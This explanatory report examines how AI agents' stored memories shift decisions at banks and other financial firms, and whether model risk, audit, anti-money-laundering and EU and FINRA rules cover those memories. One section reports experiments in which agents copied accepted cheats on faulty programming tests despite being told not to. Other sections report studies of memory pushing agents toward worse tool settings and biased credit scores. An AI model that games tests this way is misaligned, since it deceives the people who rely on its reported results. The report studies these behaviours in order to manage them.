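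Memory can also affect unrelated work. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had notes about a user's private life on professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. For example, a user's habit of skimming novels could lead the agent to run a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before merging two product catalogues. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents changed an important setting for the worse 38% to 83% of the time with the relevant kind of personal note, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral notes.

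These are worst-case figures because Dabas and colleagues had a language model rewrite each scenario over several attempts to make the effect as large as possible. As a result, the notes and the settings often shared words such as "quick". The effect persisted when they swapped notes between scenarios to break this link, but the results show that much of its size can depend on wording. 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 41% for GPT-5.4.

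Dabas and colleagues also tested three widely used memory systems that automatically selected what to store from a conversation. The systems often dropped the personal setting and kept the preference as a general instruction. A remark about cheap holidays could become an instruction to choose the cheapest option. The restaurant note began with a similar loss of context. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports that stored details about a user also shifted the reasoning that models wrote out when giving open-ended advice. The shift was medium to large, about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations depending on the model, but the tests covered only single answers and did not include a deployed memory system.

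### Prejudice in salary and credit scores

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, tested the decisions closest to those that lenders and employers make. They wrote 3,776 scenarios in which a model gives a person a score from 0 to 100, such as for salary or creditworthiness. Within each set, the person's qualifications and background stay the same and only one characteristic changes, such as race, age or income level. The scenarios cover nine such characteristics, which Ma and colleagues call domains.

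For each domain they calculated how far apart the groups' average scores were:

GBV = √[ (1/K) Σ (s_k − s̄)² ]

K is the number of groups, s_k is the average score of group k, and s̄ is the mean of those averages. GBV stands for generalized bias variance, although the formula gives a standard deviation. If three age groups with identical qualifications score 60, 55 and 50, the GBV is about 4.1. If they all score the same, it is zero. A gap in any direction counts as unfair, so users of the measure don't have to decide beforehand which group is at a disadvantage.

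To fill the memory, Ma and colleagues had each agent answer 100 general-knowledge and reasoning questions. A separate model rewrote up to 30% of the questions to include a prejudiced remark, in which the user blamed a group of people for a setback, expressed patronising concern or presented a stereotype as a statistical fact. The question itself was still ordinary, and the agent stored the whole exchange. Every 20 questions, the researchers ran the scoring scenarios without saving the answers, so that the test wouldn't add to the memory.

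The researchers tested six models with three memory systems. The scores of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash changed little over the 100 questions, even with the most prejudice in memory. Larger open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) drifted more. With 30% of questions altered, DeepSeek-V3.1's average GBV rose by 5.65 points over 80 questions with the Mem0 memory system. If there are only two groups, that rise would widen the gap between them by about 11 points out of 100. With another system, Letta, the average GBV rose by only 1.72 points. A lender's choice of memory software might therefore matter as much as its choice of model.

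Ma and colleagues conclude that closed models are generally more stable than open ones, but both groups include exceptions. Claude Haiku 3, a closed model, drifted by 2.43 points with the LangMem system, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.1 did. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small open model, hardly drifted. Ma and colleagues suggest that it was worse at picking up cues from its context. If so, larger models learn prejudice from memory through the same ability that lets them learn useful lessons.

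Prejudice about one characteristic also affected scores for others. When Ma and colleagues added remarks about a single characteristic, bias increased in 70.19% of the pairings with a different one. For example, after stories that portrayed poor people as unreliable, models often penalised racial minorities more in hiring tasks. The figure includes every increase, however small, and random variation alone would produce increases in about half the pairings. Remarks about age often reduced other biases, perhaps because they made the models concentrate on efficiency. The evidence for spillover is reasonable, but a lender couldn't use it to estimate how large the effect would be for a particular group.

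Instructing the agent to stay neutral made little difference. With LangMem, it reduced the drift by 4.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 15.2% for Claude Haiku 3. A better remedy was to have a second model, with no memory of its own, check the memory for bias and attach a label stating the bias's type and direction. This cut the rise from 5.65 points to 2.55 when DeepSeek-V3.1 was the auditor, but increased it to 6.25 when Llama 3.2 3B was, so a firm can't save money by using a very small model as the auditor.

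The paper is inconsistent about when the auditor acts. The abstract describes labelling entries when the agent writes them to memory, but the method section describes checking them after retrieval. A bank copying the remedy would have to choose between the two. A label added at writing stays with the entry, where staff can find it later. A check at retrieval leaves the stored entry unchanged, so every later decision depends on the check running again and working.

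### One accepted shortcut becomes a precedent

Staff often learn what a firm really allows by seeing what it lets colleagues do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents do the same, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The evidence is mostly about precedents that an agent sees while working, rather than memory stored from earlier tasks. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so only code written to cheat the test could pass. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' work, which showed whether an automated check had accepted or rejected each submission.

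Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even with an empty record, a third of the agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this mainly to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be marked as accepted. The agents also had a written rule, but many instead followed this description of what the system would accept.

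Correcting the record afterwards only partly solved the problem. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better if the cheat had no label. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied one labelled as accepted. Vaid didn't test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying. Knowing this would help a bank whose agents consult past files decide whether to relabel a bad decision or remove it.

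The results differed sharply between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When they saw one accepted cheat, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 96% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 58%. All three are 2026 models, so using a recent model does not reliably prevent the problem.

One experiment tested something like memory. Agents solved a problem while they could see a record of an accepted cheat, then wrote notes. Fresh agents worked on a new problem with only those notes. Of these fresh agents, 39% cheated, compared with 32% when the notes came from an agent whose record had been empty. With 168 agents in each group, a gap that small could easily be chance. When the same agent continued in a single conversation, 70% cheated after seeing the accepted cheat and 32% after seeing an empty record. The accepted cheat had a strong effect while it was in view,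 but most of that effect disappeared when only notes were passed on.

This result is compatible with that of Shao and colleagues, whose agents saw past actions together with their ratings. It suggests that what an agent writes down is important. A loan agent that stores complete files, including the fact that an underwriter once accepted one without proof of income, may pass on that precedent more faithfully than an agent that keeps only brief notes.

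### From test cases to a working lender

A bad entry harms an applicant only if the system retrieves it and the model follows it. Most of these experiments deliberately put bad entries in memory and make sure the model sees them, so they mainly measure how often models follow such entries.

Suppose a bank's agent has a harmful entry in its memory that is relevant to 2% of applications, retrieval finds it for 80% of those, and the model follows it 60% of the time. About 1% of all applications would get the wrong recommendation, or roughly six a month at a bank that handles 600. If the entry were relevant to 20% of applications, nearly 60 a month would get the wrong recommendation. These figures are invented, though the 60% is similar to Shao and colleagues' result. The experiments provide little evidence about how often agents at real firms write harmful entries or how many people those entries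 cover.

Simulations are much better than a working bank's records for establishing cause. A researcher can keep the model, the instructions and the applicant the same and change only the memory, so a difference in decisions that persists over repeated runs must come from the memory. At a working bank, the applicants, the staff and the economy all change from month to month, which makes the effect of memory harder to isolate.

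The simulations by Ma and colleagues and by Dabas and colleagues used memory software that developers can install today. Dabas and colleagues also examined the descriptions of 6,062 tools in a public registry and flagged 10% as having settings that irrelevant memories might change. They tested 50 of the flagged tools and produced the effect in 42. In one example, a note about thrift led an agent to lower the priority of a task to fix a fraud problem. The weakness exists in ordinary software, but nobody has measured how often it causes trouble there.

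The largest gap is in evidence on how memories of earlier cases change these decisions. Ma and colleagues' agents scored people for salary and credit, but had filled their memories with exam-style questions rather than earlier applicants. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) describe a compliance system that sorts money-laundering alerts and can retrieve similar past cases, including how investigators closed them. They evaluated it on synthetic data, and note that the confidentiality of real bank transactions holds back research in this area. Their main results compare the whole system with other methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the past cases.

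The simulations also leave out the underwriter, who might catch a bad recommendation or reinforce it by agreeing. Simulated users follow a script, whereas real customers and staff give irregular feedback and often none. The experiments are also fairly short. Zhao and colleagues ran some agents for more than 800 steps and saw safety continue to decline, but they note that a deployed agent could keep collecting experience indefinitely.

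Less is known about whether a firm can undo the damage. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and found few tests of whether a repair holds once the agent starts learning again. They point out that blocking one bad action doesn't show that its cause is gone. For example, a bank could delete the restaurant note, run the noodle bar's application again and get an approval. But if the agent had already used the note to write a broader one about new food businesses, it could still turn down a bakery that applies next month.

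## Do bank model risk rules cover what an agent remembers?

US banks use model risk management to guard against errors in the quantitative models they rely on, such as a scorecard that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. It covers how they develop, test, approve and monitor these models. The guidance that federal regulators issued in April 2026 leaves out AI agents, and an agent's learned rules would have fit awkwardly even under the guidance it replaced.

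### What regulators expected from 2011

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the earlier guidance in 2011. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

A memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), compares the 2011 guidance with the revised version. The 2011 guidance defined a model broadly, as any "quantitative method, system, or approach" that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be qualitative, even an expert's opinion, as long as the output was a number. The listed uses of a model included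 "informing business decisions", so a cautious bank could end up treating many tools as models.

If a tool counted as a model, the bank had to have it validated by people independent of those who built it. The 2011 text suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, which would give them less reason to approve a colleague's model without proper scrutiny. Banks were to review each model at least once a year, although the OCC told community banks in 2025 that this didn't require them to validate models annually. Regulators also wanted banks to validate material changes to existing models.

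The guidance also introduced many bankers to the term "effective challenge", which the agencies kept in 2026. It means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, the independence to be objective about them, and the standing in the bank to get them fixed. Nobody at the invented bank reviewed the restaurant note ("restaurants under two years old: recommend decline") this way. The underwriter who agreed to turn down the noodle bar had expertise, but she was reviewing one application rather than the rule behind it.

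Whether SR 11-7 would have covered that note depends on what the agent produced. If the agent estimated each applicant's chance of default, and the note moved the noodle bar's estimate from 4% to 12%, the agent looks like a model under the 2011 definition and the note looks like a change to that model. If the agent wrote only "approve" or "decline", a bank could have argued that the agent made no quantitative estimate and so was not a model. If two agents made the same mistake for the same reason, only the one that gave a percentage would clearly have been covered.

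### The text that replaced it

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13) gives the same guidance to national banks.

The new definition is narrower. A model must now be a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" whose numerical estimates rest on theory from statistics, economics or finance. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet. They also exclude "deterministic rule-based processes and software" (programs that always give the same answer to the same input) if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies their design or use.

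In the guidance's third footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." But they say a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool, process or system the guidance doesn't cover. Older kinds of machine learning that are neither generative nor agentic stay in scope.

The OCC also withdrew two older documents that were more relevant to credit and compliance decisions: a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models and a 2021 statement by the agencies on models that banks use against money laundering. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the 2021 statement let each bank determine whether a system was a model but gave some examples, including a simple stand-alone tool that flagged transactions on a single factor, which was not a model. A compliance team whose agent has learned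 to close alerts about payroll companies can no longer use that statement for comparison.

### One policy in three forms

The effect of these definitions is easiest to see if the bank's policy on young restaurants takes three different forms.

Suppose first that the bank's analysts study ten years of loans and find that young restaurants default more often than other businesses. They build a scorecard that estimates default risk and deducts points from young restaurants. This scorecard is a model in the 2026 sense. Validators would check whether the data was good enough and later compare the predicted defaults with the real ones. They would probably also ask whether ten-year-old loans are much use for judging restaurants today.

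Suppose the credit manager dislikes lending to new restaurants, and a developer adds a line of code that declines any restaurant under 24 months old. That is a deterministic rule with no theory behind it, so it isn't a model. If the manager had taken the 24-month cutoff from the analysts' default study, it would be less clear whether the rule is a model, because a statistical theory would arguably underlie its design. In both cases the line of code still has to go through change control.

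The agent's note is a third form of the same policy. It is one sentence and gives no estimate, so it isn't a model, and it isn't arithmetic. It isn't a deterministic rule either, because retrieval might miss the note or the model might not follow it, so the same application could get a different recommendation on a second run. Even the exclusion for agentic AI fits loosely, because the agencies wrote it about "models" and the note is text that a model reads. The note is outside the guidance whether or not a model's memory counts as part of the model.

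| Form of the restaurant policy | Is it a model under the 2026 guidance? | Who would normally check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a scorecard built from past defaults | Yes | Validators |
| A line of code the credit manager asked for | No, because it is a deterministic rule | Code reviewers and the head of credit risk |
| A note the agent wrote | No | Nobody, unless the bank has assigned someone |

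The coded rule isn't a model either, but the bank can manage it without validators because anyone can read the code, test it and see who approved it. So the note doesn't go unchecked just because it isn't a model. It gets neither the validation a model would get nor the checks that work for code. The only part of the guidance that clearly applies to it is the general instruction to use the bank's own governance for anything not covered elsewhere.

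The exception is when an agent's memory affects a model that is in scope. Suppose that instead of recommending a decision, the agent rates "industry risk" from 1 to 5 for a scorecard, and the note leads it to enter 5 for the noodle bar. The scorecard is an ordinary statistical model, and the agencies list input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk. A validator who noticed that the average rating for young restaurants had jumped from 3 to 5 in a month would have good reason to ask why. A bank could therefore have fairly thorough oversight of memories that change a number in a scorecard while having no oversight of memories that lead directly to a refusal.

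### A size threshold and a backstop

Many banks fall outside the guidance. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. They generally exclude smaller banks, except those with significant exposure to model risk, either because their models are numerous and complex or because they do business beyond traditional community banking. A bank that takes 600 small-business applications a month could easily be under the threshold, and then even its scorecard might be subject only to the bank's internal practices.

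For banks above the threshold, the guidance isn't binding. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The 2011 text was also formally non-binding, but it had no such disclaimer and referred repeatedly to supervisory expectations, so banks couldn't be sure how examiners would react if a bank departed from it.

A footnote preserves regulators' ability to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. The law firm Davis Polk highlights this in its summary of the changes.

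The backstop probably protects banks better than it protects applicants. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", such as losses, errors in financial statements and bad management decisions. If the agent had instead written "approve restaurants at a ratio of 1.1", and the bank had made 200 weak loans before anyone noticed, the bank could have lost money on them, and an examiner concerned with its soundness would have wanted to know how it happened. The actual note leads the bank to refuse good customers. The bank loses some interest, which never appears in its accounts as a loss, while the owner of the noodle bar may lose the business. Lending law, which applies regardless of the model guidance, is more likely to help the owner.

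### What would the old methods find?

Since the agencies have told banks to rely on their own governance, a bank might choose to apply model risk practices to its agent anyway. Some would work well. For example, the bank could list the agent in its model inventory, together with the memory it uses. Under the guidance on vendor products, a bank that customizes a vendor's model should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. This guidance also fits agent memory, which amounts to customization that the product carries out on itself without anyone writing a justification.

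Validation before first use is harder to apply to an agent with memory. Suppose validators take six weeks to test a loan agent that writes five new entries every working day. By the time they finish, the agent has added 150 entries. Its weights and the developer's instructions haven't changed, but the agent is no longer quite the one they tested. The 2026 text lets banks set the timing of validation according to how often a model changes. That works for a scorecard that analysts refit each quarter, but no validation team could repeat six weeks of work after every new entry.

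Outcomes analysis, the agencies' term for comparing predictions with outcomes, is limited because the bank has no repayment records for the applicants it refused. Validators of a scorecard at least know which characteristics it uses and can look for evidence on each, but with the agent they may not know to look at restaurants.

The agencies' advice to banks to assess risk in aggregate suits agent memory better than most of the rest of the guidance. It includes cases where several models rely on common assumptions or data. A note in a memory shared by several loan agents is such an assumption, and validators who assessed each agent separately could miss it.

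### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave national bank examiners more specific material when it published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, with a framework for examining banks' use of AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, so the term covers even a fairly ordinary loan agent.

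The framework covers credit decisions, fraud detection and risk management, among other uses. The April guidance applies only to non-generative and non-agentic systems, so the OCC describes the new framework as more applicable to generative and agentic ones. The framework therefore covers much of what the April footnote left unaddressed, at least for examiners of national banks.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, and that banks needn't use it to assess themselves. It also reports that examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk. Even so, a bank that knows what its examiner may ask about has a reason to prepare an answer. A memo from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super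 Intelligence* (2026), similarly describes the framework as an insight into what examiners may consider.

Three parts of the framework bear on an agent's memory, and one of them concerns change. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what an agent is for, what data it may use and what it may do, and reassess the risk of each use, both before deployment and after a "material change". Switching to another company's language model would surely be material, but it is unclear whether adding one note to the agent's memory would be.

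In the restaurant example, about 24 young restaurants apply each month. If the note raises the chance of a recommended decline from 5% to 73%, the number turned down rises from about one to about 17 or 18. The roughly 16 extra refusals are less than 3% of the month's 600 applications. A manager watching the overall approval rate could reasonably call this immaterial or put it down to a weak month, even though the bank is now turning down nearly three-quarters of young restaurants. The framework does suggest that monitoring should cover rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. To do this, a bank would have to decide in advance which groups of applicants to watch.

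Under the framework, banks may also adapt how often, how widely and how independently they test an agent to its rate of change and its reliance on "third-party or continuously updated models". That phrase most naturally describes a vendor that keeps improving its model, but an agent with memory can change just as continuously while the vendor's model stays the same. Because the framework lists rate of change as a separate consideration, an examiner could ask about memory without interpreting it much more broadly.

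The part on data governance comes closest to describing memory. It covers new data created through prompts, outputs, logs, feedback and embeddings, the vectors that many memory systems use for retrieval. The restaurant note fits this description because it came from logs and feedback. Data governance also deals with data's quality and its lineage (where it came from and what has happened to it since). Tracing the note's lineage would lead staff back to the three original files and the underwriter's real reasons for returning them.

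But accurate data can still lead to bad policy. Suppose the agent had written "three restaurants under two years old had files returned in March". Even if that statement were accurate and its lineage perfect, the model might decline the noodle bar because of it. A data steward who checks whether records are correct would pass this one. Somebody else has to ask whether it should affect lending, which the framework covers under permitted use and accountability. A bank that treats memory as data and leaves it entirely to its data team could easily miss that question.

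The OCC suggests that banks rate risk by its potential consequences, the agent's authority and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By the same reasoning, a seven-word note that affects loans deserves more attention than a long one about formatting reports.

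The framework covers only the OCC's own examinations. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers for examining AI. Federal agencies have also proposed guidance on third-party risk, which matters because many banks will keep an agent's memory on a vendor's service. That guidance was still open for comment in November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

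### Definitions outside the United States

Regulators in other countries have adopted or proposed broader rules. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in May 2023. Its definition of a model allows qualitative output, so a plain recommendation to decline could count. It also told banks to consider applying parts of their model risk framework to complex rule-based methods that aren't models but materially affect business decisions. Canada's banking supervisor expressly included AI and machine learning in the definition of a model in its final Guideline E-23, published in September 2025 and effective in May 2027. The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted in November 2025 on AI risk guidelines that would cover AI agents.

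The British and Canadian texts also deal with models that recalibrate themselves, which usually means re-estimating their parameters from new data. The standard example is a scorecard that adjusts its weights each month. An agent's memory can have a similar effect on decisions while every parameter stays fixed, so a supervisor would have to interpret "recalibrate" according to its purpose to include memory. That seems sensible, but a bank can't be sure that every supervisor will do so.

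### Restraint or a gap?

People in and around banking disagree about whether the US agencies were right to leave agents out. Chris Stanley defends the exclusion in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a June 2026 opinion piece in American Banker. SR 11-7 was written on the assumption that a bank could fully understand a model's behaviour before using it. Stanley argues that this is nearly impossible for systems that vendors keep updating and staff keep putting to new uses, and that the agencies were honest to admit it. He also warns that not using AI carries risk, for instance if a bank can't deploy a tool against hackers because its validation procedure was designed for loan-loss models. He thinks banks still have a duty to manage the risk of the AI they use.

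The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, complained that examiners sometimes apply outdated compliance expectations to AI and said this has made banks hesitant, PYMNTS reports. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance, saying it makes room for responsible innovation. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a somewhat different view in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), where he argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

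Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old framework suited large language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and an independent validator. Agents, however, often work in networks where one agent's output becomes another's input, and it may be unclear who is accountable for the result. The piece asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for every agent in its critical processes without making a phone call.

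It argues less convincingly that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory force whatever its label, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found the guidance to be a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The GAO's finding concerned whether agencies must submit such a document to Congress, and it didn't make the guidance binding on banks.

Elected officials have also pressed for more oversight. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite of the banking agencies, which spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance. In October, Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She was concerned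 about AI-enabled risks in general, not the footnote on agents, but those policies would also affect how firmly an examiner could respond to poor governance of an agent's memory.

The agencies seem to regard the exclusion as temporary. In April they promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request collects views but creates no rules. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described it in June as still planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

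Stanley's argument is persuasive about the language model itself, because nobody at a bank can inspect billions of weights and predict every answer, and a vendor may replace the model before the validators have finished. It is much less persuasive about memory. The restaurant note is a short sentence in plain English, so a credit officer can read it in a few seconds and say whether the bank wants it as policy. That judgement will still hold when the vendor releases a new model. When a rule emerges from raw cases, nobody can read it directly, but staff can test for it by running applications with and without those cases. Who may decide that a bank won't lend to new restaurants is an old question, and regulators could answer it without settling how to validate a language model.

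Banks lost less from the exclusion than its critics claim. SR 11-7 might not have covered the note if the agent produced only a recommendation, and its yearly reviews would have been far too slow to catch a rule that took effect the following week. Restoring the old text would put agents back in scope but would not add instructions for handling their memories. For now, banks have to cover those memories through their own governance, and they could make quite different choices without departing from the guidance.

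## When does a new memory count as a change that must be approved and audited?

Bank model guidance is only one set of rules that might apply to a new memory entry. Auditors, money-laundering supervisors and EU lawmakers also regulate changes to computer systems. Some rules apply when a program changes and others when a system starts to behave differently, so a firm's duties may depend on each rule's exact wording.

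### A clean change log and a failing control

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US public companies to assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting work. A control is any check that helps keep wrong numbers out of the accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls work. Because software performs many of these checks, auditors also test IT general controls, which govern who can change programs, who has access to them and how the company runs its computers.

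*AS 2201*, an audit standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), lets auditors use a shortcut called benchmarking. The auditor tests an automated control once to set a baseline. In later years, the auditor can conclude that the control still works without retesting it, provided the general controls remain effective and the control itself hasn't changed. The rationale is that software isn't subject to fatigue or carelessness, as a clerk is. A report of when the company last compiled each program, or turned its source code into a form the computer can run, is useful evidence that the control hasn't changed.

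A listed bank might use an agent to review its business borrowers every month. The agent must flag any borrower whose cash has fallen below three months of loan payments, so that accountants can set money aside for a likely loss. The auditor tests 25 borrowers and finds no mistakes. That winter, loan officers dismiss several flags on hotels, which usually run short of cash before the summer season. The agent writes the note "hotels: low cash from November to March is seasonal, do not flag". A year later, some hotels are failing, but the agent does not flag them. If the bank should have set aside 10% of $60 million in hotel loans, it has overstated its profit by $6 million.

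When the auditor returns, the change log correctly shows no changes since the baseline test. Nobody has altered the code, the model version or the developer's instructions, and the program was last compiled before that test. However, the control no longer works the way it did when the auditor tested it.

AS 2201 warns that automated controls may depend on "related files, tables, data, and parameters", such as the rate table behind an interest calculation. An agent's memory fits that description. The standard also treats frequent change as a reason not to benchmark an application, so an auditor who followed it carefully probably wouldn't benchmark an agent whose memory changes often.

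The risk comes more from auditors' habit of relying on program logs than from the standard's wording. The PCAOB describes benchmarking as especially effective for purchased software whose source code the customer can't modify. A vendor's agent can look like that kind of product, even though its memory grows every day.

Repeating the test might not reveal the problem either. If hotels make up 4% of the bank's borrowers, a random sample of 25 has a 36% chance of containing none. A test in June would find nothing wrong even if the sample included several hotels. The auditor gives an opinion on controls as of a particular date, usually the end of the financial year, and may need to know what the memory contained that day. The vendor may have deleted that version by the time the auditor asks.

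### COSO's approach to prompts and indexes

Most US public companies assess their controls against a framework from COSO, a group of five accounting and finance associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies that framework to systems built on language models. The document is guidance rather than law, but auditors and managers know the framework well.

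COSO tells companies to treat prompts and retrieval connectors as configuration, with version histories, approvals and rollback plans. It extends change management to embeddings and retrieval indexes. The guidance doesn't list agent memory, but many memory systems search an index of embeddings, and each new entry changes that index. Read literally, the guidance would require a documented approval every time such an agent saved a memory.

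COSO probably had in mind document libraries that people update deliberately. It also asks for documentation in proportion to a system's significance and describes the goal as "traceability, not paperwork". A company could therefore reasonably require individual approval for the hotel note and let the agent save notes about formatting without it.

COSO also distinguishes between using an AI system and relying on it as evidence that a control works. A bank relies on the agent if its accountant reads only the agent's list of flagged borrowers, which will omit the failing hotels, but not if the accountant independently checks every borrower's cash. Where a company relies on AI, COSO expects it to document the prompt, configuration and model version. A bank could document all three and still have no record of the hotel note, unless it counted memory as part of the configuration.

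A learned pattern can become outdated. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a system that recorded expenses based on past invoices missed an expense when a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing. Staff caught the omission when they compared the month's figures with what they expected. The accounting team then added alerts for changed patterns and had a controller review the logic at each monthly close.

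### The payroll alerts

New York has a more specific rule for money-laundering controls. Part 504 of the state financial regulator's rules, in force since 2017, covers state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks and some money transmitters. They must have policies ensuring that changes to their transaction monitoring programs are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited".

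A hypothetical New York bank uses monitoring software that raises an alert when a business account receives a large sum and pays most of it to many people within a day. Criminals move money this way, but so do payroll firms, which collect wages from employers and pass them on to workers. The bank gets 300 alerts a month about payroll firms. An agent closes those it judges harmless and sends the rest to investigators.

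To check the agent, investigators review 40 payroll alerts and mark them all as false alarms. The agent then writes in its memory, "payroll firms: same-day pass-through is normal, close the alert". From then on, it closes all 300 payroll alerts each month.

Forty false alarms in a row are weaker evidence than they look. If 3% of payroll alerts were truly suspicious, 40 in a row would all be false alarms about 30% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with a rate as high as 7%, or more than 20 suspicious alerts a month. Unless the bank samples the closed alerts, investigators won't see the ones that could prove the note wrong.

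The bank could have made almost the same change by exempting payroll firms from the alert rule, or by raising the dollar threshold that triggers it. Under change control, an analyst would first look up what investigators had concluded about the previous year's 3,600 payroll alerts. In this example they found 108 suspicious, or 3%. The analyst then breaks the figures down by how long each firm had been a customer:

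| Payroll firm's time as a customer | Alerts | Suspicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a year | 600 | 96 | 16% |
| A year or more | 3,000 | 12 | 0.4% |

The analyst can now propose exempting only the older customers. This would save 3,000 investigations a year and miss about 12 suspicious cases, whereas the agent's note saves 3,600 and misses about 108. The head of money-laundering compliance might still think 12 is too many and ask investigators to keep sampling the exempt alerts. The revised rule would then go through the usual tests and approval. The whole process might take several weeks, but it would produce a much better rule.

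Part 504 clearly covers a change to the threshold, and it very likely covers the agent's note too. Under the regulation, a monitoring program includes the procedures for investigating alerts and deciding which ones lead to a report to the authorities. The note changes those procedures even though the software still raises the same alerts. The bank must also document the assumptions behind its detection scenarios, and "same-day pass-through is normal" is such an assumption.

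The note also works more like a written instruction telling every investigator to close payroll alerts than like one investigator's habit. Such an instruction would be a change to the program. Each April the board or a senior officer must certify that the bank complies with Part 504, and whoever signs would want to know that the bank had stopped investigating an entire industry.

COSO's advice on AI monitoring systems would help here. It recommends that suppression rules, which tell a system to ignore certain alerts, have expiry dates and that two people approve changes to detection logic. It also recommends reviewing the quality of closed cases. If 3% of payroll alerts are suspicious, a monthly sample of 30 closed ones has a 60% chance of including at least one. Over three months the chance rises to about 94%, although the reviewers would still have to recognize the alert as suspicious.

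### European resilience rules and US brokers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has broader wording. Since January 2025 it has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Article 9 requires all changes to their information and communication technology systems to be "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner".

The article lists software, hardware, firmware, systems and security parameters. The payroll note is better read as a change to the system, because it changes how the system handles hundreds of cases. A bank could still argue that memory entries are exempt because the article doesn't list data.

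The act lets firms base their change procedures on risk, so a committee needn't meet for every memory entry. The more detailed rules issued under the act require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or implement it, so an agent couldn't approve its own entries.

US brokerage firms answer to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. Its main supervision rule, Rule 3110, is less specific about software and requires a firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's own rules. FINRA has told firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Rule 3110 doesn't require a firm to approve a new memory entry as a software change, but the firm must still supervise the entry's effects.

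For example, an agent that sorts a broker's incoming emails might learn to label angry messages about app outages "technical, not complaints". If it stops passing those messages on, the broker may fail to keep the record of written complaints that FINRA requires. The broker would have trouble defending a supervisory system that never checked how the agent was sorting emails.

In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to audit. It suggested that firms track agents' actions and decisions, and mentioned keeping logs of prompts and outputs. If those logs include the full prompt, they also capture any memory entries inserted into it. It is less clear whether a memory entry that was never used is a business record that a broker must keep. Brokers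 must keep many records for three to six years, so they shouldn't rely on a memory service that may delete old versions after 30 days.

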